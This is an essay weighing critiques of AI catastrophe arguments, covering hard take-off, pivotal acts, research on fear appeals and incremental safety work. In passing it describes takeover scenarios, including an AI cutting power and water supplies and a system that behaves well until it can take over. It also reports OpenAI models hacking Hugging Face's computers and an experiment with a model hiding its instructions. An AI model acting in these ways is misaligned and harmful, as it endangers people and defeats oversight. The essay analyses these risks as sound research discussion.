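In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb against Bostrom's book, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He thought Bostrom's argument needed six premises, most of them modest, such as that minds arise from ordinary physics and that computers can still get much faster. He was more doubtful that an AI would want to improve itself and could do so repeatedly. A surgeon cannot keep operating on the part of his own brain that is good at surgery until he is the best surgeon who ever lived, because everything in a brain is connected. Cegłowski suspected that artificial minds would be similar. A hard take-off needs some feature that the AI can keep improving to get better at self-improvement, and he saw no sign of one in the systems of 2016.

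Cegłowski also doubted that a machine could talk people into anything. An AI would start out on a server without a body, so it would have to get its way by talking. Stephen Hawking, he said, could have spent his career studying cats and still not have persuaded his own cat to get into a carrier. He also cited Australia's campaign against emus in the 1930s, which soldiers lost despite having machine guns.

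These examples leave out how people usually deal with animals. Most owners get the cat into the carrier with food or a towel, and humans have wiped out many species without using persuasion. A machine on a server also has ways to act other than persuasion, such as hacking, which is how OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026.

A machine does not have to be all-powerful to be dangerous, only more capable than its opponents. Pimentel objects that many hard problems are provably intractable, so even a superb reasoner can only approximate the answers. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program he also mentions, won because its approximations were better than those of its human opponents. It never solved Go, which has far too many positions for any computer to search.

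Go suits machines well, though, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise millions of times at no risk. A machine could not rehearse a takeover of the world in this way, and it would face armies, companies and probably other AI systems. Anyone who says it would win still has to explain which advantage would be decisive. A commenter on a recent essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport complained that the warnings never describe how AI would kill everyone. Another answered that it could shut down electricity, water, gas and telecommunications, after which the shops would be empty within weeks and most people would starve within months. This scenario needs no new science, so Kelly's objection does not apply to it. It does assume that engineers could not restore these services for months, an assumption people can investigate.

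Other defenders decline to say how an AI would overpower humanity. They argue that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without foreseeing a single move. This is true, but the beginner is sure because the champion has a record of winning, and no AI has a comparable record against humanity.

### What has dated in the older criticisms

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, adapted from his September 2017 blog post, he argued that Newton could not have explained the device and so would not have known its limits. Newton might have supposed that it would run for ever without charging, or that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people were making the same mistake about AGI. When he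 questioned whether they should fear it, they told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. He replied that nobody can refute such a claim, and called it "faith-based".

Newton would also have underestimated the phone. He would hardly have guessed that he could use it to talk to someone on another continent. Not understanding a technology is a reason to be uncertain about its powers, which may be larger or smaller than expected. Brooks partly admitted this when he quoted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and said that perhaps he should be wary of it himself.

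Some of what Brooks wrote is now out of date. He said that computers that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" had "no chance" of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play. That was true of the labelling programs of 2017, but ordinary chatbots now answer such questions about new photos. He also wrote that every new field needed its own specially prepared data and code, but a single model now writes software, summarises contracts and describes pictures.

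Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. Researchers have since run many tests of AI risk, including Anthropic's experiment with a model that hid its instructions. He also thought developers could improve a trained system only by retraining it on more data. They have since found other methods, such as teaching models to reason step by step. AI also now does part of the research on its successors.

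None of this supplies the mechanism the critics asked for, and Newport asked for it again in September 2026. A day earlier, several Anthropic employees had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. He thinks the companies avoid this difficulty by claiming their models will work it out for themselves. He calls this a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without the technical details.

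The complaint was stronger when self-improvement was only an idea. Economists now use the companies' own data to study whether self-improvement can sustain itself, and their answers, though uncertain, address technical details. Training has also given models many abilities that developers did not know how to program, so not knowing how to build something does not show that it is far away. Newport also wrote in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that the best coding models struggle to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with the number of programmers who have relied on AI agents since late 2025.

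One of Newport's readers objected that the best models scored below 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. The advance was real, but the reader exaggerated it. The best score when the test launched in March was about half a per cent. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Such rapid progress weakens confident claims that superintelligence is many inventions away, although solving puzzle games is far simpler than running a research programme.

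Newport does expect harm, mostly from further hacking. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race and therefore care less about the damage they do along the way. If he is right, belief in superintelligence encourages recklessness more than resignation. His evidence is mainly what people connected to the companies have told him, and he acknowledges that OpenAI may simply have wanted an impressive test result before going public.

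### The pivotal act

Some people think the first team with a safe and very powerful AI should use it for a pivotal act, a single action that ends the danger from all other AI projects, because one reckless project might still kill everyone. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* says that even eating ten bananas in a minute would count if it somehow kept anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AI. In practice, it argues, preventing this takes a great deal of control over the world. A hard take-off makes the idea more attractive because it could give one project enough of a lead to act alone and leave everyone else too little time to help.

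The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI company to shut down its rivals by force. Critch agreed with them that AI could cause human extinction and that the world cannot let unsafe projects carry on, but he denied that the leading company has to stop them itself. He argued that the company would probably develop other startling capabilities before it had an AI powerful enough to stop them. It could demonstrate these capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

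He also thought the plan would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. A company that intends to sabotage its competitors will struggle to cooperate with other institutions, and its own employees will trust each other less as it grows. Competitors who hear of the plan, perhaps from former employees, will fear for their safety and race harder. If the company ever gets the technology, it will be under pressure to use it before somebody stops it. Critch did want humanity to have ways of disabling computers in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he did not want AI companies to build them.

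The plan's defenders also have trouble explaining what happens after the chips melt. A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that every government would treat the company as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The company would need an AI that could defeat all their armies and more or less govern the world. Making that AI safe might be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which the pivotal act was meant to avoid. One defender conceded that destroying the chips would not be enough, and mentioned AI-driven propaganda or tiny machines that keep destroying new chips, without claiming that either was realistic. Another would use AI to make fast-running copies of the best human thinkers' brains, which could watch other projects and intervene precisely. This proposal covers what should happen next, but it relies on technology that nobody has and on an AI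 that people would already have to trust.

In 2022, one of the defenders replied to Critch that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite its frightening results. He reasonably asked why a demonstration of dangerous AI would be any more persuasive. Critch answered that people who compare the acts alone ignore the damage done by planning them. That is a fair point, but it does not answer the question.

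In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many people and institutions could change the world's course through many separate acts. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters to disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until it was more specific. MIRI's later draft of an international agreement answers some of these questions, but its supporters still have to explain why governments would sign it.

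### A complete theory of alignment, found in advance

People who expect only one attempt naturally want a complete and correct theory of alignment before anyone builds the machine. Cegłowski describes the goal as a "moral fixed point", a set of values that stays the same through thousands of rounds of self-improvement. He quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and jokes that someone should now go and write the code.

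He expected the attempt to fail because programmers cannot even build a secure webcam. Code that experts have checked and used for years can still contain crippling errors. A design flaw in a software contract on the Ethereum network had recently let someone drain tens of millions of dollars. He also compared the project to early twentieth-century efforts to put mathematics on a strict logical foundation, which he said ended in disaster.

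That comparison proves less than he suggests. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question in arithmetic. But mathematicians still prove particular theorems, and engineers can prove that particular programs meet their specifications. It is harder to know that the specification is right, because a proof might show that a system will always follow a formal rule but cannot show that the rule captures what people mean by "help people". Nobody has explained how to check this before a superintelligence starts acting on the rule.

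*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a critic who compares early safety research to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that capable AI already exists and that researchers can use it to improve methods such as training on human preferences. This is a good argument for starting early, but it relies on experiments with existing systems, which is very different from having a complete theory in advance. MIRI did work on theory and judged that its effort had largely failed.

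### Aligning one system and leaving the rest to it

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss what they call a "tempting plan" to make a superintelligent AI safe and then rely on it to solve humanity's other problems. They think this makes sense in many cases. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, criticised this way of thinking in their 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They point out that some people expect AI to deliver commercial fusion power and thereby solve environmental problems. Fusion might come too late, and cheap energy would not by itself settle who loses water to a data centre.

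In 2016 Cegłowski had quoted Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who was similarly worried that many young AI researchers hoped machines would spare them the messy business of politics and society. This hope lacks an account of how knowing an answer would lead people to accept it. A superintelligence might help a great deal with problems that remain unsolved because nobody knows the answer. But other problems remain because people disagree about what they want or who should pay. An AI could suggest a compromise, but someone would have to decide whose wishes it should serve and what to do about those who refused.

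MacAskill and Moorhouse partly fill the gap themselves by warning that some challenges will arrive before superintelligence can help and that people need to start on some solutions well in advance. Müller and Spielkamp quote this warning mainly as another sign that superintelligence draws attention away from present concerns, but the warning also limits the plan. Some defenders would first use AI systems that people can still check to help with alignment research, so that no one has to trust a superintelligence at the outset.

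Müller and Spielkamp also complain that such plans treat superintelligence as a fact to prepare for, rather than as one possible outcome that people can promote or avoid. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the effective labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, so life can go on as usual only if current trends practically stop. Trends do sometimes stop, and Brooks gave the example of storage on a $400 iPod, which rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth slowed because nobody needed to carry that much music. AI companies have more reason to continue than Apple had, but extrapolation cannot show that they will succeed.

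Müller and Spielkamp, like Cegłowski, distrust arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, because the result outweighs every present concern. The criticism is sound where people argue this way. But MIRI's leaders think extinction is very likely, and anyone who believes them can conclude that the matter is urgent without counting future generations.

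### The comparison with religion

Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". In his account, believers imagine building an equivalent of God rather than starting with God, and what they build will be either benevolent or a devil that has them at its mercy. They say everyone must act now, and they need money. He counted four ways in which a superintelligence might make people immortal, including resurrection from other people's memories. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) brought the talk to new readers in June. Academic critics make similar criticisms. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds "magical thinking" and religiosity in ideas about AGI and repeats an old joke about "the rapture of the geeks".

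Belief in a coming singularity does resemble religious belief. Kelly noted that Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity by 2045, was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 97 and seeing it. A person with so much to gain from a forecast has reason to distrust his own judgement. The comparison fits pessimists less well, since they expect to die and offer no rescue through faith. They may still enjoy feeling that few others understand.

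Cegłowski distinguishes the "inside view", which means judging an argument on its merits, from the "outside view", which means judging it by who is making it and in what circumstances. In his example, someone who hears an irrefutable case from visitors in robes that a UFO is coming should still suspect a cult. This is sensible advice for people who cannot check the argument, because clever people can make nearly anything sound convincing. But he says that the outside view ignores an argument's content, so it can justify caution but cannot show that a claim is false.

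His own talk contains two good examples. It opens in 1945 with physicists asking whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. They settled that question, which also sounds like prophecy, by analysing the nuclear reactions. Later he imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook to the alchemists, who would learn that people can now turn base metals into gold, though the gold is radioactive. The explanation would sound like mysticism to them. A true claim about a new technology can sound just like a religious or magical one, so people have to examine the mechanism. A commenter in *Pivotal acts means something specific* makes a similar objection to the rule that heroism never makes a big difference. If humanity ever faced an exception, people who relied on the rule would have no warning.

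### Faith in muddling through

Those who fear a hard take-off can make the same charge against their critics. Pimentel writes that every important technology provoked a panic and then became normal. "The world adapts," he says, and he sees little reason to expect AI to be different. Kelly told his readers that they could relax. Neither explains how society would adapt if a dangerous system improved faster than people could respond. By the critics' own standard this is magical thinking, because it assumes a decisive effect without describing the steps that would produce it.

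Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that people put too much trust in their ability to correct problems as they arise. They compare waiting for a clear warning to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Even a soft take-off might last only ten or twenty years, which is not long for governments and industries to reorganise. But they assume from the start that sceptics are mistaken, and they sort the objections by type of error. The bare possibility of a disaster also isn't enough to show which preparations are worth making.

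The counter-charge does not apply to every critic. Newport wants outside intervention because he does not expect the companies to reform themselves, and Müller and Spielkamp propose assessments of how AI affects people's fundamental rights. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the alignment researcher Rohin Shah as saying in 2019 that things had a 90 per cent chance of going well by default. Shah explained that AI systems will probably fail in ways that people survive before they fail in ways that kill everyone, and that developers will learn from the early failures. For that to work, the failures have to come early enough, and developers have to correct the cause instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again.

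## Whether talk of catastrophe makes people give up: experiments and surveys

Yudkowsky, the staff of MIRI and the employees who signed the open letter all kept working after they concluded that AI might kill everyone. They are a poor sample for testing whether this belief makes people give up, because those who do give up have little reason to write essays or sign letters. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see either a frightening message or something else, then comparing what the two groups believe and do.

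### When frightening messages work

Psychologists have mostly studied frightening messages about health, such as warnings about smoking. A leading theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. It holds that people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious, they consider whether the recommended remedy works and whether they can carry it out. According to the model, people who believe both try to deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while people who doubt either try to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of warnings about excessive drinking, uses Witte's terms for these two responses, danger control and fear control.

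A warning that a machine could kill everyone within days, before anybody can react, describes an extremely severe threat and rules out most of the usual remedies. Witte's model predicts that many people who hear only this will avoid thinking about it. But people who expect a hard take-off can also recommend action beforehand. MIRI asks for an international halt, so the reaction to its warnings should depend partly on whether readers think governments could agree to one.

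Avoiding a frightening subject differs from fatalism because someone who avoids it may still believe that action would help, while a fatalist believes it would not. Noah Smith, for example, became resigned after thinking about the subject, not by avoiding it. Both attitudes lead to inaction, so researchers cannot distinguish them in an experiment that measures only what people do.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. People who saw the more frightening messages ended up closer to the recommended attitudes, intentions and behaviour, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This is a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message was closer to the recommended position than about 61 per cent of the comparison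 group.

The messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the remedy works or that they can manage it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages still worked without such a statement, although some theories predict that they would backfire. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear backfired on average.

Results vary a great deal between studies. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect on people's intentions without an efficacy statement (−0.01 standard deviations) and a large effect with one (0.81). But in a small study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the message worked very well with no reassurance (1.42) and had no effect when the only reassurance was that people were capable of exercising (−0.11). Each of those last two figures is based on 40 people, so chance could explain some of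 the difference.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether too much fear is counterproductive. In 21 comparisons, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so a moderate loss of effectiveness remains possible. Messages in 89 of the samples used the word "death", and none of the three predictions they tested about mentioning death was supported.

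These results count against the idea that frightening people generally makes them give up. They support the narrower claim that a warning is much less effective if it offers no remedy. It is uncertain how far they apply to AI, because most of the studies recommended something people could do for themselves, such as exercising more, and no personal step of that kind would align a superintelligence. Frightening messages also worked better when they asked for a single action rather than a repeated one, which suggests it would be easier to persuade people to sign a petition than to spend years on safety research.

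Scholars still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that these appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. But it is much easier to change what people say than what they do, and only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

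### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because nobody can prevent it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act on it. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a passage of literature.

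Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

One of the eleven approaches was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. It increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach, but it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. At first sight, this is what critics of AI doom would expect.

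Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest learned helplessness as one possible explanation. People who had just read about an overwhelming problem may have felt that planting a few trees was futile. Alternatively, some participants may have run out of time. The approaches that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest to complete, and the tree-planting task came at the end of a survey that was supposed to take about 15 minutes. When the researchers adjusted for the time each approach took, some of the reductions remained, but five of the other approaches now increased tree planting.

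Helplessness is also a poor explanation for two of the other reductions, because neither came from a gloomy message. One message appealed to people to join in and work together, and the other asked them to write a letter to a child, to be read in the future, about what they were doing for the climate. An encouraging approach that stressed the power of collective action increased support for climate policies among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately, but it did not get more trees planted than the literary passage did.

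Support for policy is probably more relevant to AI than individual effort, because a treaty or a testing regime needs governments. On average, the gloomy message did not reduce support for climate policies, but it did reduce support among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. This could be a larger problem for warnings about AI, because participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 on a scale from 0 to 100, and probably fewer people accept that a machine could overpower humanity within days.

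A hard take-off would also leave less time to act than climate change does. In the first of two papers titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) compares climate change to a soft take-off and likens a hard take-off to a rise of 100 degrees in a week. People who hear about climate change can believe that cutting emissions later will still do some good, but in a hard take-off only earlier preparation could help. A warning about a hard take-off might therefore discourage people more than the climate message did. It might also give them a better reason to act now, if it explains what they can still do. The climate experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

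Experts' intuitions don't help much in predicting these effects. In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict how the approaches would affect American participants, and neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Critics who are sure that talk of doom makes people give up, and campaigners who are sure that it will rouse them, are making similar predictions.

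### Experiments with messages about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the related complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits.

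Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

This is some evidence against one form of fatalism, in which people who fear the end of the world stop caring about smaller problems such as biased software. It is weaker evidence against resignation, because someone can be very concerned and still think that nothing will help. Participants also read only a few headlines, far less than someone who has read about doom for years. The experiments tested individual members of the public, so they don't show whether talk of extinction affects what governments regulate or what funders pay for. Hoes drew a limited conclusion in a University of Zurich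 news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about closer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 respondents to check this. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they know the practical problem well but also have an interest in which messages campaigners choose.

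None of their three explanations requires despair. People may ignore a warning because they don't believe it or don't see what it has to do with them, whereas a fatalist believes it and sees that it concerns them. The health research supports the point about people's own lives. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing personal risk improved intentions and behaviour, but they found only partial support for the prediction that stressing severity alone improves attitudes and nothing else. A message about human extinction is severe, but readers may not think it is about them. The reluctance to think about death is a weaker explanation, because mentioning death in health warnings made little difference.

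Hoes and Gilardi compared catastrophe with immediate harms and benefits, not a fast take-off with a slow one. Testing the complaint about hard take-offs would require messages that are equally alarming and differ only in the speed of the take-off. Researchers could tell half of the participants that AI might go from human level to overwhelming superiority in three days, and the other half that it might take ten years. Within each half, they could tell some people what governments and developers can do beforehand and leave this out for the rest. They would then ask participants how much difference they think preparation makes, and give them the chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a politician. All the messages would need to take the same time to read, to avoid the difficulty in the climate experiment.

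If the critics are right, people who read about the three-day take-off should do less than people who read about the ten-year one. If this difference disappeared when the message also described what people could do beforehand, the discouragement would come from leaving that information out, and writers could add it without changing their forecast. If the difference remained, the forecast itself would be discouraging, although it could still be true.

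### Researchers who have believed it for years

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would provide little evidence about alignment researchers. Members of the public read one message and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas a researcher may have expected catastrophe for ten years, chosen a career because of it and made friends who agree. Researchers who could not bear it may have left, in which case those still working are unusually resilient. Long exposure could also wear people down gradually, as Yudkowsky's admission of reduced effort suggests. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to follow researchers for several years, including those who leave the field, and see whether people who become more pessimistic then do less work.

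In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes how technical audiences react when they first hear about AI risk. Some people deny the problem. Others accept it but argue against trying to solve it, sometimes because they think it is unsolvable. Still others propose an oversimplified, instant solution. The last two reactions are close to the fatalism and magical thinking that critics complain about, but Russell saw them in people who were new to the subject. His account is an informal observation about AI risk in general, and he does not say how common each reaction is.

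Experts have also become more willing to take an intelligence explosion seriously. Yampolskiy recalls that in 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical overall about an explosion and about large-scale loss of control. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies were worried enough about both to sign the open letter. Neither group is a representative sample, so we cannot infer what share of researchers changed their minds. Experts can also take an explosion seriously without being certain of it. The AI experts in METR's forecasting study thought even a much milder acceleration unlikely, and people with forecasts like theirs have little reason to treat the outcome as settled.

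*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the arguments that prominent guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast made about the effects of AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two AI models independently split each argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third reconciled their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

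Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk in the study, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The counts below come from its catalogue of the arguments for those conclusions.

| Argument | Speakers | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI will escape human control | 10 | 10 |
| There is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term | 10 | 10 |
| Complacency and denial are delaying safety work | 6 | 6 |
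| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns | 4 | 4 |
| The first failure may be irreversible, so there is no second chance | 3 | 3 |
| Extinction scenarios rely on oversimplified models and are "magical thinking" | 2 | 3 |
| Gradual development lets people add safeguards at each stage | 2 | 2 |
| Comparing AI to nuclear weapons implies an unwarranted fatalism | 1 | 1 |

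Only one speaker objected to fatalism, and the objection was to a comparison with nuclear weapons rather than to a hard take-off. Four speakers complained that fear of doom leads to too much regulation, which is nearly the opposite worry, because people who have given up don't campaign for restrictions. The six who blamed complacency evidently thought more caution would help. The pessimist closest to resignation argued that survival requires halting AI development, which would take a massive and unlikely public outcry.

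Two optimists also gave a reason to think effort is pointless for now. They argued that the danger is distant or its timing very uncertain, and that if it is centuries away, people today can hardly influence the outcome and their descendants will be better placed to act.

The study also bears on the charge of magical thinking. Across all the AI topics it covers, 76 per cent of conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims implicit. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises behind them than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47. These figures give no reason to think that pessimists skip more steps than optimists. An unstated premise is also not necessarily a missing mechanism, because people in conversation often leave out steps they think obvious.

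The counts cover only the guests of one podcast, chosen by its host, so they do not measure how common a view is among researchers. They also cannot show whether an argument is sound, which Koçak and colleagues did not try to judge.

The study is more useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent were about forecasts and only 11 per cent were about values. A separate project that brought opposing experts together for months reached a similar conclusion, although few of them changed their minds. If that conclusion is right, better evidence about how AI develops could narrow the dispute, but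 accusing the other side of despair or wishful thinking probably won't.

One pair that Koçak and colleagues compare is Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who appeared in different episodes. One of their root disagreements is whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four of their others follow from it. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He points out that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

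## How incremental safety work is supposed to reduce risk

LeCun is confident in countermeasures because engineers made cars and aircraft safer step by step. Supporters of incremental safety want to make AI safer the same way, although they disagree about the source of the danger and who should make the corrections.

### The correction loop and its conditions

The method is a loop with four steps.

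1. Developers test a system with limited abilities, or let a limited number of people use it for limited purposes.
2. They and outside observers look for failures.
3. The developers find the cause of each failure and correct it.
4. They trust the system with more important work or build a stronger one, and begin again.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how self-driving cars improved over repeated rounds of testing. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, where engineers collected better data for improving the software. AlphaZero went through a similar cycle in a few hours by playing games against itself. The cars took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

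The cycle of finding and correcting failures makes AI safer only if failures appear before they are fatal, small failures resemble large ones, corrections keep pace with the technology, and developers act on what they find.

Incremental safety work relies on failures that people can notice and survive, as when a judge looks up a court case and finds that a chatbot invented it. But if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, its first visible failure could come too late to correct. Incremental work also helps only if small failures share a cause with large ones. Teaching a chatbot not to insult people may do nothing to stop a stronger system from seeking power, just as working with steam pumps does not teach an inventor about brakes.

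People can be slow to correct a fault even when everyone knows about it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of MD5, a formula that programmers used to check that nobody had altered a file. Experts knew in 1996 that it had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Whether developers respond to a failure depends partly on how much it harms their business. Narayanan and Kapoor think the self-driving company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence over safety problems. Social media companies had less reason to change. Researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, so a company can deny that its product is to blame.

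These conditions are easier to meet in a soft take-off than in a hard one, but a soft take-off does not guarantee any of them, because developers can ignore a warning even for ten years.

### How risk adds up over many steps

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the loop depends on learning. Suppose AI reaches superintelligence in 50 steps, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that nobody survives. The chance of surviving all 50 is 0.99^50, or 60.5 per cent, so the total risk is 39.5 per cent.

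If people learn enough from each step to cut the risk of the next by a tenth, the risks are 1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on, and the total risk falls to about 9.5 per cent. The benefit is smaller if stronger systems are more dangerous.

| Change in risk from one step to the next | Total risk over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| No change | 39.5% |
| Lessons cut it by a tenth | 9.5% |
| Greater power raises it by a tenth, then lessons cut it by a tenth | 32.7% |
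| Greater power raises it by a fifth, then lessons cut it by a tenth | over 99% |

Small steps help only if people learn something from them. Dividing the same progress into 100 steps with a risk of 0.5 per cent each gives a total risk of 39.4 per cent, almost the same as before. A company that releases a slightly stronger model every month without finding out why the last one misbehaved gets little safety from its gradual approach.

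The example also assumes that each lesson reduces the risk, but people who accept the threshold success curve would say that only the last few do. And it treats every lesson as equally useful, although lessons from early steps may not apply to later ones.

### LeCun's comparison with jet engines

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as saying that worrying today about the alignment of superhuman AI is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects people to make AI safe through "iterative refinement", and he accepts that slight mistakes may hurt some people in the process. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he mocks the idea that anyone would put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it and hope that it didn't blow up. Airliners became very safe after decades of careful engineering.

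He is right that nobody solved the safety of jets in advance with a single theory. But no crash endangered the rest of the world, and engineers had a long time to make flying safer. By Barak's figures, commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Barak thinks AI could go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. A general AI's safety is also harder to measure than an aircraft's, because an aircraft either lands safely or does not, while a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

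LeCun's comparison therefore depends on AI developing slowly enough, and in 2023 he called a hard take-off "utterly impossible". Christiano replied that this was too strong. He also found Yudkowsky's most extreme version hard to believe, but possible, and he put the chance of a take-off lasting months at more than 10 per cent, depending on the definition. A safety plan should account for even a 10 per cent chance.

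LeCun had also written that, at worst, developers would fail to find a good way to make the systems safe and so would not deploy them. Christiano distinguished this from the claim that there is no danger. Someone who expects companies to see the danger and stop has good reason to support measurements that would reveal it and institutions that could slow development. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company such as Meta, where LeCun then worked, would stop.

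### Barak's layers of defence

Barak, who teaches at Harvard, expects much faster progress than LeCun. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that AGI would be technically possible within two to four years. He still favours incremental work because he expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of today's models, so lessons from current models will carry over. For the same reason, he doubts that a safety method that shows no sign of success on current models will work on later ones.

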